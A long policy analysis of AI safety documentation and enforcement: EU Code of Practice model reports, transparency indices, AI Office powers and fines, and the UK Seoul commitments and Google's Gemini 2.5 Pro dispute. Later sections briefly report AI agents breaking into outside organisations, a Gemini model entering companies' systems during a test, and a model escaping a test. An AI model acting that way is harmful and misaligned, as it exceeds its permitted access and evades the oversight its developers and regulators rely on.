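The figure of 319 pages comes from *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer had already read several similar cards and skipped much of what hadn't changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, likewise left out the parts of OpenAI's card that looked as he expected. If regular reviewers skip large parts of these cards, a business customer with only an afternoon to spare will probably read very little. A ten-page summary of the main results and safeguards might inform the public better than a 300-page card.

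Both cards nevertheless contain much of what a public summary under Measure 10.2 would need. OpenAI's card has chapters on safeguards and on the capabilities the company tracks. It also covers some subjects that the Code assigns to the Model Report, including the company's internal use of the models and the ways they could cause harm, and it has a change log.

No company seems to have published a document that it calls a summary of its EU Model Report. This doesn't show that any signatory has broken the Code, because the Code doesn't prescribe a title and a company could reasonably offer its system card as the summary. But without that label, readers can't tell whether the card contains everything the company considers necessary under Measure 10.2, or whether the company thinks the measure doesn't apply.

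OpenAI has come closest to publicly explaining how it meets the Code, with the outline that Daws reported on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin to impose fines. Such an outline can help readers understand the company's general practices, but they still need a particular model's card to learn about its risks.

California's SB 53 also requires developers of the most advanced models to publish reports on them, so a company that publishes a system card isn't necessarily doing so because of EU rules. Companies can use one set of documents for both the EU and California, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on sources that include SB 53.

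### How much a named tester proves

An outside tester's name in a card shows that somebody other than the developer examined the model, but not how much access the tester had, who paid, or whether the tester could publish an unwelcome result. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A tester that charges a fee for one project might meet this definition, but one that earns most of its income from a single developer probably wouldn't.

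The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their external testers. It criticises other companies for disclosing little about whether their testers were independent and free to publish. The experts who graded companies for the index concluded that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

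The AI Office should know more than the public about outside evaluations. Signatories must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators had, or arrange for the evaluators to tell the Office directly when it receives the Model Report. The public has to rely on the company's account unless the evaluators publish their own.

### How six companies compare

The index also allows a comparison with developers that publish less. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models in the table above. It used public documents and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The table below covers the six largest Western developers in the index.

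| Company | Published its own safety framework | Answered the survey | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Findings on tests and their documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B+ | C+ | Strong tests of autonomous research and misalignment; no independent audit |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ | Broadest coverage of risks |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ | Model cards slightly less detailed than the other leaders' |
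| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | D+ | More testing than before, but none for manipulation |
| xAI | Yes | No | D | D- | No data on automated AI research; weak elicitation |
| Mistral | No | No | D- | F | Little or nothing to assess |

The grade for information sharing covers much more than documentation, so a company could document its models thoroughly and still lose marks for its politics. Only a few of the ten indicators concern documents about models or safety practices, such as whether the company publishes its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave. Others concern lobbying, whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

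The risk assessment grade is more useful here. Its indicators include which dangerous capabilities a company tests for, how openly it describes its elicitation, and whether outsiders can test the model before release. But the graders relied mainly on what companies had disclosed, and the institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Mistral's F may mean that it tests very little, or that it tests more than it publishes.

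This uncertainty matters for Mistral in particular because it has signed the Code. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should have a Framework from it, even though the institute found no published one. Mistral could argue that publication wasn't necessary under Measure 10.2, but an outside reader can't test that argument without seeing the Framework.

The institute also couldn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose their protections. Signatories must describe them in the Model Report, so the AI Office can examine a risk that outside graders had to leave out.

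### A broader measure of openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from researchers at Stanford University and other institutions, gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclosed. The average was 40, a significant fall from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported in a longer article of the same title that xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest results in the index's history. Neither company shared any information about its training data, its models' risks or its efforts to reduce them.

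The scores cover much more than safety, including what companies disclose about the environmental and societal effects of their models. All 13 companies disclosed little or nothing about these effects. A company with a detailed system card can therefore still receive a mediocre score.

They also describe the period before the EU duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models, which include Claude 4, OpenAI's o3, Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok 3, Mistral Medium 3 and Gemini 2.5, all available before that date. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the centre of a UK dispute over Google's safety documentation. The next edition should give a better idea of whether the duties have changed what companies publish.

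How the researchers gathered information may also have affected the results. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Companies that took part could presumably point to disclosures that an outsider might miss.

Kevin Klyman, who worked on the index, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the index, independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Bommasani also helped to lead the work on the Code's Transparency Chapter.

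### Whether publication should be compulsory

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* argues for "more aggressive policy interventions" where important information is missing. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to be very open. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it. If so, Measure 10.2 will have the least effect where the public has the least information, because companies that dislike publishing make the initial judgement about whether it is necessary.

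Publication lets outsiders dispute a company's judgement. In his review of the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model hadn't reached the company's second threshold for biological risks, but wanted to know what score would have. He disagreed with the card's conclusion on a threshold for AI autonomy, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz may be wrong, but he could make this argument only because Anthropic had published its reasoning. If the company had sent the same pages only to the AI Office, customers and other researchers would have had to trust both the company and the officials.

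A compulsory rule would also be fairer to candid companies, because every company would have to answer the same questions. OpenAI was the only company that told the Future of Life Institute how its external testing related to internal use of its models. It said that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. This is good advice, but competitors that stayed silent may have had the same problem and avoided the criticism.

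There were reasons for the Code not to require full publication. A detailed account of how testers got around a safeguard could help someone else do it. Developers also worry about trade secrets. xAI's lawsuit over California's training-data law rests partly on this argument, which would apply even more strongly to parts of a Model Report. But these are reasons to remove certain passages, which Measure 10.2 already allows, not to let a company publish nothing.

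Companies might also write more frankly to a regulator than to the public. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google face a growing number of wrongful-death claims over their chatbots. If an engineer writes that a filter misses one dangerous request in fifty, that is useful to the AI Office, but the company's lawyers may not want a plaintiff to read it. Mowshowitz observed that much of the GPT-6.2 card has to be there "in case something goes wrong", which suggests that companies already write partly with later blame in mind. The Code addresses a similar problem with serious incidents by specifying that reporting one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

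This is a strong argument for keeping the full Model Report confidential. It is a much weaker argument against a compulsory summary, because the AI Office would still receive the frank version and could check the summary against it. Companies might soften the full report to avoid an awkward comparison, but the AI Office can ask for the underlying test results.

The Commission could ask companies for a public summary of every model with systemic risk. The summaries would use fixed headings, and companies could leave out whatever Measure 10.2 already lets them remove. Anthropic and OpenAI could write one from their existing system cards in a few days. Mistral and xAI would have more work to do, but readers would learn more from their summaries.

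## How the AI Office checks the documents and what it can punish

The AI Office can ask a provider for documents, test its model, require changes and, in serious cases, order it to take the model off the EU market. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply whether or not a company signed the Code of Practice.

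### What signing the Code changes

Most large Western developers signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

| Position | Companies | How they show that they comply |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and others | By following the Code |
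| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | By following the Code on systemic risk, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Refused | Meta | By other means throughout |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) still described Meta as the most prominent non-signatory in May 2026. According to the Commission's own account, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most providers of the most advanced models are signatories.

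xAI has therefore promised the AI Office a Framework and Model Reports, even though it publishes little about safety. Meta has made no such promise, but it must still assess and reduce the systemic risks of any model in that class.

A company that has signed the Code can use it to show the Office how it meets the Act, and the Office mainly checks whether the company follows the Code. A company that has not signed has to explain its own methods and show that they are good enough. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with the Code's. They also say that non-signatories should expect more requests for information and more detailed questions, because the Office will know less about how these companies work.

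Suppose an invented company, Brackwater, launches its model Heron 2 without signing the Code. The Code requires five random samples from each test, but Brackwater offers officials the complete test logs, which is arguably better. It also has no written plan for the model's next six months, so it would have to argue that the Act doesn't require one. Brackwater can choose its own format, but it has to write both the safety documents and a justification of why they are sufficient.

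Signing may also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments a company made in a code of practice, but doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A company that kept its commitments and made an honest mistake would presumably pay less, but signing probably wouldn't help a company that then ignored the Code.

### Dialogue and requests for information

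The Office still prefers to start with the technical compliance dialogues it has held since 2025, and the Commission expects them to continue and perhaps intensify.

The Act also provides for an optional "structured dialogue" before the Office uses each of its main powers. Under the Commission's procedural rules, an invitation to one restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine.

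The first formal power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, the information required, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for their answers. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can also prompt a request when it needs information for its work.

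Because the Office can request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, companies that aren't signatories may later have to supply much of what signatories send at launch. Meta, for example, doesn't have to send a Model Report at launch, but the Office could ask for its test results, its safety margins and its reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable.

### Whether a company can ignore a "simple request"

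Press accounts differ on when the Commission can fine a company for not answering a request. Euractiv reported that the Commission can do so only after a second request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) cites a lawyer who says that the Commission can fine a company for a refusal alone.

The confusion probably comes from other areas of EU law. In competition cases, and under the Digital Services Act for online platforms, the Commission can send a "simple request" for information or demand it by formal decision. It can fine a company for giving a false answer to either, but it can fine a company for not answering only if it has adopted a decision. Mätzler notes that the AI Office headed its first requests, in August 2026, "Simple request for information".

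The AI Act doesn't make this distinction. Article 91 describes one kind of request, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that "failed to comply with a request for a document or for information" under Article 91. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) don't create a category of simple requests either. They do refer to a formal decision when the Commission wants access to a model, so the drafters could have required one for these requests too.

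As the text is written, the lawyer is right that the Commission can begin proceedings without sending a second request. But before it can fine the company, it must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send its preliminary findings, and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

Euractiv's account may still describe what the Commission intends to do, since the Commission is free to send a reminder first. Article 91 also gives that account some support, because it requires a request to mention the fines for bad answers but not the fine for giving no answer. A company that ignored a letter headed "simple request" could argue that the heading and the missing warning made a reply seem voluntary. That argument might reduce a fine, but it would be a risky reason not to reply. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, had told the European Parliament that requests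 would become mandatory in August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

### Testing a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the member states' AI Board, when the information it has received is not enough to assess compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

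The procedural rules make this power stronger than it looks in the Act. The Commission can ask for the model's parameters, its source code, and access to the computers that host it, with as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the company might learn which questions the officials ask and train its next model to answer them well.

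The Commission can appoint independent experts to run tests instead of using its own staff. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it worsens the shortage of qualified testers, because many people who know how to test the most advanced models learned to do it on contracts with the developers.

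Without this power, EU officials spent months trying to get access to Claude Mythos Preview after Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations in April 2026. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model during the same period. A Commission spokesperson said the Office would make sure it got access to Mythos from August "if needed". By the time Virkkunen answered the Parliament's question about staffing, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. ENISA can help the Commission but doesn't enforce the Act.

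### Ordering changes and stopping a launch

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Office therefore cannot use this power unless it can test models well.

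A company can avoid an order by offering commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. Christoph compares this to settlements in competition law. Suppose the Office finds that Heron 2 helps with cyberattacks whenever customers switch off a filter. Brackwater might commit to keeping the filter on for everyone. This could solve the problem in weeks, whereas appeals against a fine might take years. If Brackwater broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

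The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These include preventing a company from putting a model on the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

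So the Commission can try to stop a particular launch, although no company needs its approval to launch a model. This would be hard because the Commission must identify a duty that the company is already breaking, and many of the duties begin only when the model reaches the market. The company could also argue that the Commission has given itself a power that legislators never granted. The Act authorises procedural rules for evaluations and for cases that may end in a fine, but those provisions don't mention interim measures.

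### How fines work

The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, ignoring a request for information or answering it badly, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for failures over information and access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four.

The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 percent of turnover for larger ones. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. If Brackwater had a turnover of €40 million, its maximum would be €15 million, or 37.5 percent of turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would presumably ask for much less, but the maximum is still higher relative to turnover for a small company.

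Before deciding, the Commission must give the company the documents mentioned in its preliminary findings, with trade secrets removed. The company can reply in up to 50 pages, plus evidence. If the Commission imposes a fine, the company can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce it, though the Court can also increase it.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Its own investigative steps can restart that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops, so a provider that has never published its training content summary can't avoid a fine by waiting.

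The table below shows which failures are enough for a fine by themselves, for a model that the rules already cover.

| What is missing | Enough for a fine? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model will pass 10^25 operations | Yes | Article 52 requires it |
| Technical file, or information for downstream providers | Yes, unless the open-source exemption applies | Article 53 requires both |
| Training content summary | Yes | Article 53 requires it |
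| Evaluation of a model with systemic risk, or report of a serious incident | Yes | Article 55 requires both |
| Answer to an Article 91 request | Yes | Article 101 names this failure |
| Framework or Model Report | No | Only the Code requires them |
| Public summary of a Model Report | No | Only the Code requires it, and only in some cases |
| System card | No | Neither the Act nor the Code requires one |

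The Office could still ask a signatory without a Model Report how it had assessed the model's risks, and the company couldn't rely on a code it had not followed. If the company refused to answer, or had never assessed them, the Commission could fine it under the Act.

### The requests of August 2026

Several hacking incidents were already in the news when these powers took effect. Two days earlier, on 31 July, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about what their models had done.

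The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Virkkunen described the contents to Euractiv but didn't name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received one.

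The questions to more than 30 companies were about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training content summary or had not answered its earlier, informal questions about copyright.

The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. It asked how they protected their models and buildings, including against theft of a model by people or an AI. It asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored the use of a model after release. Mätzler confirms that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

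Security against theft and outside testers' access are well-chosen subjects, because public documents contain little about them. The Commission didn't send the safety questions to every leading developer, because it had been in close contact with some for months. A company that didn't receive them may therefore have been more open with the Office, although the public can't check this.

Little is known about the replies. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted Virkkunen on 1 September as saying the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. The requests may have prompted companies to publish some of the training content summaries that the AI Accountability Lab found between August and December, but the start of enforcement alone could have done the same. The lab was also still searching for summaries it had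 missed, so some of those it found may have been published earlier.

The next known step on safety was an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into outside organisations, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. An investigation need not mean formal proceedings towards a fine, because the Commission can use its other powers before it opens any. The Commission also has to work out whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were doubtful about how far the Commission's powers extend. By then, Google had disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

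The Commission doesn't seem to have announced a fine, a model evaluation or an order under Article 93 by early December 2026.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office also depends on reports from people who can see things its own staff can't. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels for reporting suspected breaches and commits the Office to treating the reports confidentially.

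| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems that the Office supervises |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible violations of the Act |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Breaches by the provider of that model |

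If a model provider refused to give the firm in Lyon the information it needs for its contract-checking tool, the firm could complain through the downstream channel. If the Commission opened proceedings because of the complaint and later wanted to close them, it would first have to hear the firm's views. But the firm may hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, two of the three channels require complainants to give their names, and the Office keeps case files for ten years after closing them.

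Whistleblowers may be the AI Office's most valuable source when it checks safety documents. If a company ran a dangerous-capability test eight times and reported only the mildest result, officials could read the whole Model Report without suspecting anything. If an engineer who knew about the other runs tipped them off, they could use Article 91 to ask for all eight results, and a false answer would expose the company to a fine.

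Members of the public have no equivalent channel for complaints about a model's documents. A novelist who can't find a model's training content summary can't use the channels for downstream providers or people who work with the company, and the general Complaint Tool covers AI systems rather than models. She can still write to the Office, but the gap is odd because legislators intended the summary for people like her.

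### Whether the Office is too cautious or too small

Before enforcement began, Christoph warned that the AI Office would lose credibility if it kept deferring to informal talks. As a comparison, he cited the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, when it opened formal proceedings against the social network X within months. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings.

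By that standard, the AI Office started quickly, sending requests three weeks after its powers began. But while the Commission named the platforms it was investigating under the Digital Services Act, Virkkunen would not say who had received the August requests.

The Office has good reasons to talk to companies before taking enforcement action. It can influence a company's tests while the company is still designing them, and engineers may speak more freely when nobody is building a case against them. Methods for testing AI models are also changing fast, so the Office could easily lose a case that depended on whether an evaluation was good enough. There may be political reasons too. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, notes that large EU fines on American technology companies have angered President Trump.

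These reasons are much stronger for safety assessments than for the training content summary. Officials can check whether a summary exists and whether the company has filled in each field, without testing a model or settling a scientific dispute. Companies had a year of cooperative supervision to produce one, and many didn't. The Commission could reasonably open proceedings against a provider that still has no summary after a formal request, while continuing to talk to other providers about how to measure biological risk.

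Virkkunen told the Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that holds the new powers at 36 people in late July. McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

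Forty people can probably read the documents. If 15 providers each sent four Model Reports or updates a year, at 200 pages each, the unit would receive 12,000 pages, or 300 per person. Testing takes far more work. If the Office tested each provider once a year on each of the Code's four main risks, and each test took five people 20 working days, the 60 tests would take 6,000 working days. That would occupy about 27 people all year, leaving 13 to read the reports, hold the dialogues, follow up incidents and prepare cases against companies with far larger legal teams.

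The Office can't test on that scale with its own staff, so it will have to choose a few models and rely on companies' documents for the rest. Outside experts could help if the Office can find enough independent ones. It could also publish how many requests it has sent, how many companies answered on time and how many had to correct their documents. None of those figures would reveal a trade secret, and they would let outsiders judge whether the dialogues are working.

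## What companies promised the UK, and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The UK relies on voluntary pledges for safety documentation, and the most detailed are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In August 2025, a group of lawmakers accused Google of breaking these commitments when it released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google didn't miss a deadline for its safety report, because the commitments set none. But it took five months to disclose that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model and had received it only after the release.

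### From Bletchley to Seoul

In September 2023 the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. The government asked about nine subjects, including what companies report about their models. Six companies published their policies on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) also lists a seventh, Inflection. At the end of the summit, companies and governments agreed that governments should help to test new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The Seoul commitments followed on 21 May 2024, although some press reports on the Google dispute wrongly date the Seoul summit to February.

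Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. Of the original signatories, Meta later refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI signed only its safety chapter.

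### What the Seoul text requires

The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the official text, which AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, reproduces. The text has an introduction and eight numbered paragraphs.

In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their most advanced models at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system". They should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent testers or their home governments. The risk assessment is the only firm promise about what a company does before every release, and a company can keep it without showing anyone the result.

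Under paragraphs II to IV, each company sets the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose that threshold and describes how it will keep its models below it. If it can't keep a model below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy that model. Under paragraphs V and VI, it keeps improving these methods and makes people inside the company responsible for them.

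Companies can change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. OpenAI changed its rules in April 2025, when it stopped assessing persuasion as a risk before a release, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

In paragraph VII, the companies promise "public transparency" about all of this, with two exceptions. A company can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Commercial sensitivity alone therefore doesn't justify withholding information. The company should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including its home government, as appropriate.

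A footnote defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google this is the United States, even though Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, is based in London. The UK therefore has no special claim to Google's unpublished test results. If Brackwater, the invented company in Leeds, signed, the UK would have a special claim to its results.

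Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing their models' risks. A company can involve no outsiders, but it must then say so. The exceptions in paragraph VII don't appear in paragraph VIII.

The introduction adds a promise to report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The text doesn't mention model cards, system cards or any other report on a single model, though this promise sounds like a description of a model card. The commitments Google had made at the White House in July 2023 were more specific. According to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, those commitments called for a report, including safety evaluations, on every major new public release, but didn't give a deadline either.

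Suppose Brackwater signed the Seoul commitments, assessed its model Heron 2 in May, released it in June and put one page of results on its website in December. Customers would have good reason to complain, but it would be hard to identify a sentence in the commitments that Brackwater had broken. The commitments also appoint no one to judge whether a company has complied and set no penalty.

The commitments set a deadline for only one document, a general safety framework, which each of the first 16 companies had to publish by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 of the 20 signatories with such a policy in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM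 had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices. These eight companies, two-fifths of the signatories, had not clearly kept the promise that is easiest to check, and none seems to have faced any consequence.

### How Google documented Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. It advertised the model's lead on common benchmarks but published nothing about safety tests. That week, the newsletter Transformer noted that the word "safety" didn't appear in the announcement and that outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Within days, Google opened the model to all free users of its Gemini app, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

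On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who was in charge of the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card when the finished product came out. Google didn't answer Fortune's question about whether AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model.

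The first card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has seven numbered pages and devotes more space to scores in subjects such as coding and mathematics than to safety results. It gives five automated scores for safety and tone, all relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main safety limitations it lists are that the model refuses too many harmless requests and can sound "preachy". Google mentioned tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, and mentioned no outside testers.

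Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called this documentation "meager". He suspected that Google hadn't finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back results until a model was available to everyone. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

A 17-page version followed on 28 April. Google's updated card of 9 May covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive behaviour. For each area, Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could do severe harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of these levels, but it did reach an alert threshold for cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the critical level as an early warning. In response, Google planned to test its models more often and speed up work on safeguards. The public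 had been using the model for almost five weeks before Google published its cyberattack results.

The updated card mentions outside testers but doesn't name them, and its section on weapons reports only Google's own tests. This leaves a gap on chemical weapons. Google's experts didn't grade open-ended answers about chemistry because the outside testers covered that subject.

Some of the ordinary safety scores also changed between the two cards, although both cards described the same March version of the model. In April, Google reported that the model broke its safety rules on images 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, after Google had improved its tests, the difference was 0.8 points. Google warned that the two sets of results weren't comparable.

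Google published a much longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in late June. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* found that none of the documents published up to then named the outside testers or disclosed whether any government was among them.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter from 60 lawmakers to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatures, from 14 members of the House of Commons, 22 members of the House of Lords and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and specify who tests each model and when.

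Google replied that it was keeping its promises. It told TIME that AISI and outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It acknowledged that AISI had received the model only after 25 March.

### Which accusations hold

The table below compares the complaints by the lawmakers and PauseAI with the Seoul text.

| Accusation | Relevant wording | Assessment |
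|---|---|---|
| Google released the model without a safety report | "Public transparency" about risk assessments, with no date (VII) | True, but not a clear breach |
| Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment | Assessment before deployment; outside evaluations "as appropriate" (I) | Not shown |
| Google published only a minimal card, without details of outside tests | Public reporting of capabilities and limitations (introduction); explanation of outsiders' part (VIII) | Fair about outside tests, but Google had published much more about its own by August |
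| Google would not confirm whether governments had tested the model | Explanation of how outsiders, such as governments, take part (VIII) | Holds |
| Calling a public model "experimental" doesn't excuse Google | "Deploying", which the text doesn't define (I) | Holds, but makes little difference |

Google never promised to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on the day of release. The lawmakers could answer that information about a model's risks is most useful when people are deciding whether to use the model, and that most readers of the commitments would have expected it then. If Google had wanted an extra month to publish, it could have asked for one when it signed. That is a good reason to be disappointed in Google, but the commitments still set no deadline. The two exceptions in paragraph VII, for commercial secrets and the risk of misuse, wouldn't have helped Google justify the delay,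 because in April it blamed the experimental status of the release instead.

PauseAI inferred that Google had broken its promise to test the model before deployment because the model card was late and did not mention outside testers. But late publication is weak evidence of late testing, and Google said from the start that it had tested the model before releasing it.

The updated card contains better evidence for the critics. In it, Google explained that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 would not reach a critical level. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, it can assume that models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. Google may therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before it finished testing it for dangerous capabilities. The card summarizes these tests but gives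 no dates for them.

Even if it did, extrapolating from an earlier model is arguably a way to assess risk, and paragraph I doesn't prescribe a method. According to Google's later results, the prediction was correct. But the cyber result shows that the new model had used up some of the safety margin, which would have been useful to know before launch.

AISI's late access doesn't prove a breach of paragraph I either. The paragraph lets the company decide which outside evaluations are appropriate, and AISI isn't part of Google's home government. Google doesn't seem to have disclosed when the other outside testers received the model. If they had it before 25 March, Google could show that it had considered independent results in time.

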